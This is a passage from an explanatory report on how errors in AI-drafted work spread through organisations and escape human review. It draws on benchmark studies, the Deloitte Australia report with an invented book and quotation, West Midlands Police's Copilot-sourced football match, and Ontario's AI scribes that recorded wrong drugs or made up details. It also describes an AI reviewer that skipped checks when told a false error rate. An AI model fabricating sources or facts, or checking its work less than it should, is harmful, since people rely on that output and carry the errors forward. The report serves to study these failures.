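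*DocOps* (2026), which tested agents on office documents in several agent frameworks, suggests what the checks would need to cover. The agents made edits that looked sensible in isolation but lost track of the sheet order or of hidden sheets. Some broke formulas or validation rules while making the requested change. Rereading the file afterwards was not enough, because a broken formula can still display a believable number. The findings support Microsoft's point that the tools must suit the kind of file, but they also show that an ordinary agent framework does not automatically provide suitable tools.

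Python code is the clearest exception to the general picture. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 on it, the threshold Laban and colleagues set for calling a model ready for delegated work. Microsoft puts the strong models' average loss on Python at under 1 percent. No other field came close. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and highly repetitive data than on ordinary prose, which fits earlier findings that they do best where a program can check the answer during training. The models were rearranging and restoring existing Python code, so the result is weak evidence of whether new code will work in production.

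Progress has also been fast. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o ended at 14.7, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, ended at 71.5, so the average loss fell by two thirds in 16 months. GPT-5 ended slightly below GPT-4.1, but the three later models in the series each beat the one before. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

Results for those newer models mostly come from single tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page ranks models on professional spreadsheet problems. The best model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 43.1 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7 percent. Surge AI sells data and testing to AI developers, and it set the problems itself. The ranking suggests that demanding spreadsheet work is still hard for new models, but it doesn't measure how much damage one would do over 20 edits.

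### Models that see their own mistakes

Each edit in DELEGATE-52 starts a new session, so the model gets the damaged file but no record of its earlier work. In one long session, it gets both. Sinha and colleagues, whose horizon formula appears in the previous section, tested whether that record makes further mistakes more likely.

One study tested models on a task that required no planning and no knowledge from training. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models managed the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

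The accuracy of single turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as right if the model adds the correct number to whatever total it had, so earlier mistakes in the total don't by themselves explain the drop. The two remaining possible explanations were that the model struggled with the growing length of the text or that its own wrong answers influenced it.

Longer runs contain more mistakes, so observation alone could not separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were almost perfect, so length was not much of a problem for them. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, which the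 paper calls *self-conditioning*.

Self-conditioning probably results from how language models are trained. They learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a probable continuation. The error rate therefore rises as mistakes accumulate, and long jobs turn out worse than a constant error rate would predict.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in one family of models. Qwen3 models trained to "think" first through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, were as accurate at turn 100 after a wholly wrong record as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may shift a model away from continuing the text and towards getting the answer right, or that it may help to delete the reasoning from earlier turns before each new one. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not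 remove the effect, and asking them to check their own answers helped only in part. Deleting the earlier turns did help, which suggests that the invoice firm should start a new session for each invoice.

Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in one go. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 additions. But a sum can be split into parts and done in any order, so these results may not apply to tasks where each step depends on the last.

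The running total is an artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real jobs. They also report self-conditioning in three agent tests that are more realistic. Models without self-conditioning still make ordinary errors. OpenAI's o1 and o3 reason before they answer, but both finished DELEGATE-52 with scores of about 48.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

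An AI system can also give different results when it does the same task twice. Many tests miss this because they run each task only once. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each task five times. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

Some of the tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web and work with files. The others came from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where they could. The results still varied, because small differences in how a busy server does its arithmetic can change a model's output.

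Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^*k* is the share it solves every time. If the firm's AI system has an 80 percent chance of handling any invoice correctly on each independent attempt, then in five attempts it would get nearly all of the 1,000 invoices right at least once (0.2⁵ is only 0.0003), but only about 328 right every time (0.8⁵ is 0.328). Another system that always handles the same 800 invoices correctly and always fails on the other 200 would score 80 percent on both measures.

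The second system is easier to manage because its failures are predictable. The first would be better only if the firm could reliably recognise a correct attempt, since it could then run every invoice five times and keep a correct result.

To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues take the share *p* of successful attempts at each task, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest were not reliably better than the older ones. (An earlier preprint contained a mistake in the calculation, so consistency figures quoted from it may be wrong.)

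Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a problem and so vary more between attempts. The measure may also partly explain this result, because a model that fails all five attempts at a task also scores 1 for consistency, and weak models fail every attempt on many tasks.

### Why reliability rose less than accuracy

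The study's overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness measures how well an agent performs when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format, or someone words the request differently. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

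Gains in accuracy and reliability are hard to compare directly because they are measured in different units. Most models already handled failing tools and changed formats almost perfectly, so those parts of the reliability score had little room to rise. The results for the separate parts are easier to interpret. The newer models gave more realistic confidence levels overall and broke fewer rules. They were still sensitive to wording, even though requests such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should be treated the same.

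A firm that wants to check only the doubtful cases most needs an agent to be less confident when it is wrong. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence for every invoice, its average confidence matches its accuracy, but the clerk still can't tell which invoices to check. Agents have generally become better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also the error the invoice firm has most reason to fear.

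The study covers only two sets of tasks, each with a single way of connecting the model to its tools. Rabanser and colleagues did not test commercial agents such as Claude Code or Codex, which might be more reliable. An AI model also judged which rules the agents had broken. On the other hand, setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

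Until models are always right, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a firm can use them. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

They therefore recommend that testers run each task several times, vary the wording and conditions, and repeat the tests as the surrounding software changes. They also say developers should work on reliability directly instead of expecting it to come with accuracy. Organisations should set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial into production, as aviation authorities do when they certify aircraft systems before they enter service.

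They also recommend stricter requirements for agents that work alone. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, they argue, but should not act without supervision. At the invoice firm, the AI system could prepare payments as long as the clerk approved them. This would work only if the clerk found most of the errors, and the failures in DELEGATE-52 often left documents looking normal.

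## How does a wrong draft become an accepted fact in an organisation?

Once a defective document has passed review, the people who use it next have less reason to doubt it than the reviewer did, because they know somebody approved it and they rarely see the AI system's draft or its sources. Five mechanisms can then lead a whole organisation to treat the error as true. All five also apply to human mistakes, but an AI system can produce far more text that looks finished.

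### How doubts and sources disappear

Suppose the invoice firm's AI system reads a smudged price list from a new supplier. It reports a unit price of €11 and adds that the second digit could be a 4. A clerk types the price into the purchasing records, which have no field for noting uncertainty. Everyone who looks up the price afterwards sees a number that seems as certain as the others.

Summaries can turn a tentative claim into an accepted fact by dropping its caveats. Phrases like "according to one supplier" or "if the trial goes well" are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. If each caveat has a 70 percent chance of surviving a retelling, only about 24 percent will remain after four. Later readers may question a sum that looks wrong, but they can't tell from the summary that a caveat was removed.

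A polished format can also suggest that someone has checked the content. This used to be a reasonable inference, because people who wrote full footnotes had usually read the sources. Suppose the firm's staff carefully check half of its reports, and that 90 percent of the checked reports look polished, compared with 20 percent of the unchecked ones. The chance that someone has checked a polished report is then 82 percent. If an AI system makes every report look polished, that chance falls to 50 percent. Readers who still go by appearance will trust many reports that nobody has checked.

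### How one error becomes many

The real price on the smudged list was €14. The supplier's next invoices are legible and charge €14, but they look like overcharging when the firm compares them with its records, so the clerk deducts €3 per unit from each one. The buyers use the €11 in their budgets, and the sales staff use it to set customers' prices. When the supplier complains two months later, the firm can correct the record in a minute, but the budgets and quotations still contain €11, and nobody has a list of them. Even with this error, the firm's records are 99.98 percent accurate, because only one of 5,000 prices is wrong.

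A defect can also go unnoticed until an unusual case triggers it, like the missing instruction on credit notes described earlier. Suppose an AI system drafts a rule for the firm's software that assumes the day comes before the month in dates. The rule works for two years because all the suppliers are European. Then the firm's first American supplier sends an invoice due on 04/05, meaning 5 April, and the software schedules the payment for 4 May. The software would reject 04/18, since there is no eighteenth month, and 04/04 is the same either way, but for 132 days of the year it would record the wrong date without warning. By then the clerk who approved the rule may have left, and after two years of correct payments few people would suspect it.

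Errors are hardest to remove once they enter the records that the firm uses for later work. The firm's AI system looks up earlier bookings to decide which account a new invoice belongs to. If it books one roof repair as an improvement and the clerk misses the mistake, that booking becomes a precedent for the next roof repair. After a few months there are a dozen such bookings, and a bookkeeper checking the latest one finds eleven others that agree with it. All twelve come from one mistake, so their agreement is not evidence that the latest booking is correct. Starting a new session for each invoice does not help, because the system reads the mistakes back in from the records. If the firm corrects only the original booking, the system will still find the other eleven.

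### An invented book in a government report

Deloitte Australia's 2025 report on a welfare system shows several of these mechanisms. For this case and the two after it, we describe where the defect entered, which checks it passed, who found it and what harm it caused.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, to review the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments. The department allowed Deloitte to use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. The known errors came from other uses of AI. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said its team gave AI tools two jobs at the end of the review. One was to shorten an existing summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a court case about automated welfare debts. The other was to complete the draft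 citations from a list of sources and format them to a style guide. One of the tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two models that did badly in the editing test described earlier.

Both jobs look clerical, which may be why nobody treated them as risky. But completing a citation means filling in missing details, and this can replace a visible gap with a believable but invented title and page number. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, has six footnotes that credit the legal author Lisa Burton Crawford with a book she never wrote, and each gives a page range. The same title appears in the footnotes of what seems to be the companion Statement of Assurance, dated 18 June.

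The summary of the court case was wrong too. It attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis", at paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders have no paragraph 25 or 26 and do not contain those sentences. The report also gave the case a reference number that belongs to an unrelated migration case, in three places.

Deloitte wrote that its staff had been trained to check AI output against sources, and that their review had corrected some errors but missed others. The department also looked at the footnotes, and on 1 July, three days before the final report was due, an official emailed Deloitte a list of 12 problems (DEWR, *TCF Assurance Review*, 2025). Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The invented book was cited without a link, so a check for broken links could not have caught it.

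Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). On 22 August a journalist asked the department and Deloitte about four of the sources. The same day, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the quotation from the judge, which was in the main text. The first round of corrections had covered only what the journalist asked about. Deloitte then ordered a full review under its chief risk officer, while the department went through the footnotes one by one and marked several sources as impossible to find.

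Deloitte proposed replacing the invented book in all six footnotes with a real chapter that Crawford wrote with two colleagues. The chapter shows that a real source on the subject exists, but it doesn't show what the original sentences were based on. Deloitte maintains that none of the corrections affects its findings. That may well be true, since much of the review concerned the system's code and business rules, which don't depend on a law book.

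The direct cost was small. In *Urgent response requested* (2025), Rishniw, the department's deputy secretary, asked Deloitte to return its final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte did so, and the refund was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The damage to the report's credibility is harder to measure. Rishniw wrote that the errors risked undermining the substance of the analysis. Readers who do not trust the footnotes may ignore correct findings.

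### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. After heavy public criticism, the group planned to reconsider the decision on 24 October, and its chair asked West Midlands Police for a written report on the evidence. The police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs did not play each other that day.

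The police inspectorate traced the error by interviewing staff. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector to the home secretary, reports that one interviewee attributed the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report's content never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help write the report. The most senior level of the force still approved it. A report from a senior commander would have looked to the advisory group as if it had passed the usual checks.

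One officer told the inspectors that the force then drew its main media messages from the report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that some of the force's key claims about violence at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated these claims to the advisory group and then to Parliament.

Outsiders exposed the problem in November, when *The Sunday Times*, which had a leaked copy of a police document, asked the Dutch police about it and they did not recognise parts of the account. The British force was slow to learn where the false match came from. Its chief constable told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. He corrected this in January 2026, more than ten weeks after the force wrote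 the police report.

He retired the same month. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him and four others for possible misconduct. One of the four is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

Some coverage blamed the ban itself on AI. For example, the full headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* places an AI error "behind" the decision. The dates do not support blaming the false match, because Cooke found it only in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group had decided. The IOPC says that report "underpinned the decision", which can be true only of the decision to keep the ban. The claims about Amsterdam might have had an earlier influence, but the committee does not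 give a date for the Copilot query.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and links only the false match to AI. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessments. One inaccuracy was the claim that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. If so, the Paris figure was attached to Amsterdam somewhere between a video call and the report, possibly without AI. The officer on the call had turned his handwritten notes into an email and thrown the notes away, so nobody can now establish what he heard.

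### Wrong drugs in draft medical notes

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Other doctors and pharmacists rely on the note, sometimes years later, so an error the doctor misses can cause harm long after the consultation.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province chose AI scribes for its health workers. The province's purchasing agency tested the products on two simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). Of the 20 scribes the province approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and 9 made up information.

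In this case the errors entered in the first draft, and the product selection process failed to catch them. The agency had the test results and approved the scribes anyway. The auditor found the errors by going back to those results. The tests involved no patients, so these errors harmed no one, but the auditor warned that such mistakes could lead to "inadequate or harmful treatment plans".

Twelve of the 20 products got a drug wrong, but two consultations are far too few to show how often any one product would do so in a clinic. The tests assessed only the scribes' drafts, so they do not show how many errors a doctor would correct before signing or how accurate doctors' own notes are.

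The possible consequences are clear, though nobody has measured how often they occur. A wrong drug in the record may have no effect until another doctor prescribes something that would interact with it, or avoids a suitable medicine because of an interaction that cannot occur. Meanwhile, a referral letter may repeat the error. If the hospital then uses an AI system to summarise the patient's history, the drug will appear in two of the source documents, and the summary may present it as well established.

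### When nobody mentions the AI

*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of content came from and who or what changed it. Deloitte's client lacked this record even after it knew about the errors. In September, Rishniw complained that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused them, and noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The corrected report does mention AI. According to Deloitte's list of changes, the methodology now records the code analysis tool that the department had approved, but the list has no such entry for the two jobs that produced the errors. On the web page for the corrected version, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the department refers to "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" and does not mention the rewritten court case.

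Many people keep quiet about using AI at work. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 32,352 workers in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, and 55 percent said they had presented AI output as their own. Only 58 percent of the workers intentionally use AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, so the 55 percent is presumably a share of those users, or about a third of all the workers. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* gives 57 percent for a slightly different group, those who were not open about their use of AI or avoided revealing it.

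The researchers collected the answers between November 2024 and January 2025, and people may have become more open since then as AI use has become normal. The answers also don't measure the quality of the work, since someone who presents an AI draft as their own may have checked every line of it.

The next person still loses information they need to check the work well. Suppose a careful bookkeeper at the invoice firm sends her manager a memo on new tax rules, and an AI system wrote most of it. The manager knows that her figures are nearly always right and reads the memo quickly. But her record comes from work she did herself, so it is a poor guide to this memo's reliability. The manager will also look for the wrong kind of mistake. People who cite a tax ruling have usually seen it, so the manager might check the paragraph number but probably wouldn't check whether the ruling exists. The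 official who tested the links in Deloitte's footnotes made a similar assumption. And if somebody finds an invented ruling, the firm cannot tell which of the bookkeeper's other memos to recheck.

### Data cascades

Researchers described a similar process in machine learning before text generators became common. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They introduced the term *data cascades* for chains of events in which problems with data cause growing harm downstream, and found that 92 percent of the practitioners had experienced at least one.

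The causes were often mundane, such as poor documentation or developers unfamiliar with the field their data came from. The effects tended to appear late, often once a system was in use, and by then the people who had collected the data might be out of reach. The researchers considered many cascades avoidable and blamed working habits that reward building models more than looking after data. The 92 percent comes from interviews with a small group working in areas such as health and farming, so it does not show how common cascades are in AI projects generally.

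A text generator can make errors harder to find and correct. When a sensor fails or a worker skips a question, the data often contain a gap or an odd value, and analysts have routine methods for finding both. A text generator can fill the gap with something that looks exactly like a correct entry, so those methods miss it. It can also invent an entry with no source behind it. If a nurse writes down the wrong weight, someone can weigh the patient again, but nobody can check Deloitte's invented book against the original, because there isn't one.

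Errors in generated text can also spread faster. In the projects that Sambasivan and colleagues studied, bad data usually had to pass through model training before it affected anyone. A generated sentence can go straight into a report, and other people can quote it the same day.

Generated text is easier to check, though. Discovering that a sensor has drifted can take months of investigation, but anyone who had looked for Crawford's book in the publisher's catalogue would have known within minutes that something was wrong.

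## Why do reviewers miss errors in AI drafts?

Deloitte's invented book and the football match that never took place got past people who could have found the error in minutes. Reviewers miss errors like these for four main reasons. Suppose the invoice firm's AI system prepares a payment with the wrong bank account number and the clerk approves it. She may have trusted the system more than its record justified. Her attention may have slipped because the last 200 payments were fine. She may not have known this supplier's usual account because she no longer enters its invoices herself. Or the payment may have looked so tidy that she saw no reason to open the original invoice. Lack of time, which the next section covers, makes all four worse.

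### The ironies of automation

Researchers described most of this long before language models existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise automatic controls in industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, including watching for failures of the automation. So the operator has to judge whether a machine is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

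Bainbridge added that even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who has to take over may be out of practice just when the situation is unusual. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation", brought together research on complacency and automation bias. *Complacency* means watching a machine less closely than one should, which happens mostly when other tasks compete for attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants, which can lead people to miss a problem the machine didn't report or to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded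 that both depend on how people direct their attention, that experts are as prone to them as beginners, and that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

Bainbridge's operators watched a process as it ran, while the clerk can stop and reread an invoice. But like them, she has to find the mistakes made by a system that is usually right.

### Accepting the machine's answer

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary sources. Half of the physicians got the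 recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The graders did not know which physicians were in which group.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some recommendations with errors averaged 73.3 percent. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because only half of the second group's recommendations were wrong. If that group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it averaged only about 62 percent on the three altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation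 was probably even larger.

Both groups had AI advice, however, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done without it. A low score on the altered cases could mean that the errors misled them, or only that they didn't have a good answer to help them. For a rough comparison, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians without a language model had a median score of 74 percent on a rubric that covered much the same skills. If Qazi's physicians would have done equally well unaided, the wrong recommendations lowered their score by about 12 points. This is only a guess, because the doctors in the two trials came from different settings.

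Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared management consultants working with and without GPT-4. They deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly but that looked like ordinary consulting work. According to the study's figures as cited in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6 percent of those with GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who also got an overview of how to prompt it. So wrong AI output can leave people worse off than no AI. But the task was chosen to make this likely, so the result doesn't show how often such tasks come up.

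Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and presented them as the output of a new AI product, so the study measures responses to a label as much as responses to a real system.

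Automation bias is harder to find in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose consultations a chatbot had supported with the notes of doctors who worked without it. If the doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, a classifier should have been able to tell the two sets apart, but it did little better than chance. The recorded diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial did not specifically test wrong assessments, so it does not show whether the doctors would have noticed one.

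### When errors are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In "Rare items often missed in visual searches" (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for a type of object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Someone who hardly ever finds anything gets used to answering "no" and gives up sooner. Reading an invoice is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a clerk.

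Her catch rate might fall for this reason if the AI system improved. With four steps that are each 95 percent accurate, 185 of the week's 1,000 invoices are wrong. Suppose she finds 70 percent of them. The table shows what happens if the steps improve and she finds a smaller share of the errors.

| Each step right | Wrong invoices | Clerk's catch rate | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 185 | 70% | 56 |
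| 99% | 39 | 70% | 12 |
| 99% | 39 | 30% | 28 |
| 99% | 39 | 0% | 39 |
| 97% | 115 | 30% | 80 |

At 99 percent accuracy, the number of errors that escape review falls from 56 to 12 if the clerk stays as alert as before, and to 28 if her catch rate drops to 30 percent. The lower catch rate erases about a third of the improvement. Even if she approved everything unread, 39 wrong payments would go out, still fewer than 56. Weaker review could more easily undo a smaller improvement. If the steps reached only 97 percent accuracy and her catch rate fell to 30 percent, 80 errors would escape, more than the original 56.

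A falling catch rate can also be sensible. Lijo, an independent researcher, models checking as a search with diminishing returns. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Each further minute finds about 1/*κ* of the remaining defects. Each defect found saves *c*, the later cost of an escape, minus *R*, the cost of a repair. Another minute is worth spending while the share of drafts with an unfound defect is above *κ*/(*c* − *R*). A reviewer who weighs the costs correctly stops at that level, no matter how high the share was at the start.

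In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and wastes the equivalent of 600 minutes if it escapes. The reviewer should stop checking once only 0.85 percent of drafts still contain a defect. If the AI system gets 20 percent of drafts wrong, she should spend about 16 minutes on each and will find 96 percent of the defects. If it gets 2 percent wrong, she should spend about four minutes and will find 58 percent. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with a defect. A more accurate AI system therefore saves review time but doesn't reduce the share of defective drafts that go out, unless it is accurate enough to need no checking.

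In this model, it is safer to overestimate the system's error rate than to underestimate it. If the reviewer believes that 2 percent of drafts are wrong when 20 percent are, she checks each one for four minutes instead of the 16 she should, and 8.5 percent of the drafts go out with a defect. She appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra defects she misses turn that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If she instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, she loses only about seven minutes a draft.

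The clerk could easily underestimate the system's error rate, because her corrections include only the errors she catches. If she catches 30 percent of the 39 wrong invoices in 1,000, the system seems to be wrong 1.2 percent of the time instead of 3.9. That would seem to justify even less checking, so she would catch fewer errors and the system would look more accurate still.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' accounts, and it could look up the original figures one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of the briefs contained an error.

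When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of these reviews it looked up either none of the brief's nine figures or all of them. At an error rate of 2 percent it usually checked nothing, and from 10 percent upwards it always checked everything. Lijo also gave it 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30 percent and told it that the rate was 3 percent. It made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

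The AI reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when it didn't look up such a line. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3 percent figure as unverified but checked nothing.

As Lijo points out, the experiment is not direct evidence about people. It tested one model that followed the cost figures in its instructions, and at low error rates there were too few defects to show how many would escape review. But it shows that a false belief about the error rate can be enough to make a capable reviewer useless.

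People adjust to the errors they see, though perhaps not enough. In the Microsoft Research study *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly.

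The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's apparent value fell by 20. They were also too low throughout, which looks more like distrust than automation bias. Both results may be reasonable, since the participants had to write their own prompts and could not be sure of doing it well.

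Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the clerk reacts the same way, a blunder on a simple invoice will not make her much warier than a mistake on a hard one. However, the study measured whether people wanted to use the tool, not whether they could find its errors.

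### Checking work that someone else did

A clerk who enters an invoice by hand learns things that the finished record doesn't show. She knows that one digit was smudged, that the discount was on the second page, and that she hesitated between two accounts. If she only approves the AI system's record, she sees the account it chose but no sign that the choice was difficult. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators. An operator who steps in during an emergency first has to work out the current state of the process, which she would already know if she had been running it.

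Over time, the clerk may also lose the general knowledge that makes her a good reviewer. After two years of approving payments, she will have entered few difficult invoices herself, and a new colleague may never have entered any.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of AI agents work on scientific problems for several weeks and estimate that they would need months to review the results. They suspect they also lack the ability to review some of them. When a result took months to produce, they argue, nobody could sign more work than they understood, because producing it required understanding it. Now a person can sign work they have not read, and others cannot tell from the signature. They add that people are not necessarily better reviewers than agents. Agents found and corrected every known error before any person looked at the work, although nobody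 independently checked the same material for errors the agents missed.

Peer review shows how well experts check other people's work when no AI is involved. Reviewers judge a study from the written paper and usually know nothing else about how it went. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers took three papers that a journal had already accepted and added nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, examined each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29 to 33 percent. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that in an earlier study with an invented paper, 68 percent of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

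These figures may make peer review look worse than it is. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other eight, while a clerk has to find every error in a payment that will go out. Flaws in the design of a medical trial are also harder to spot than a wrong total. But the figures are still a useful baseline. A firm whose staff catch only 30 percent of the errors in AI drafts can't blame the AI until it knows how many errors they catch in each other's work.

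### When nothing looks careless

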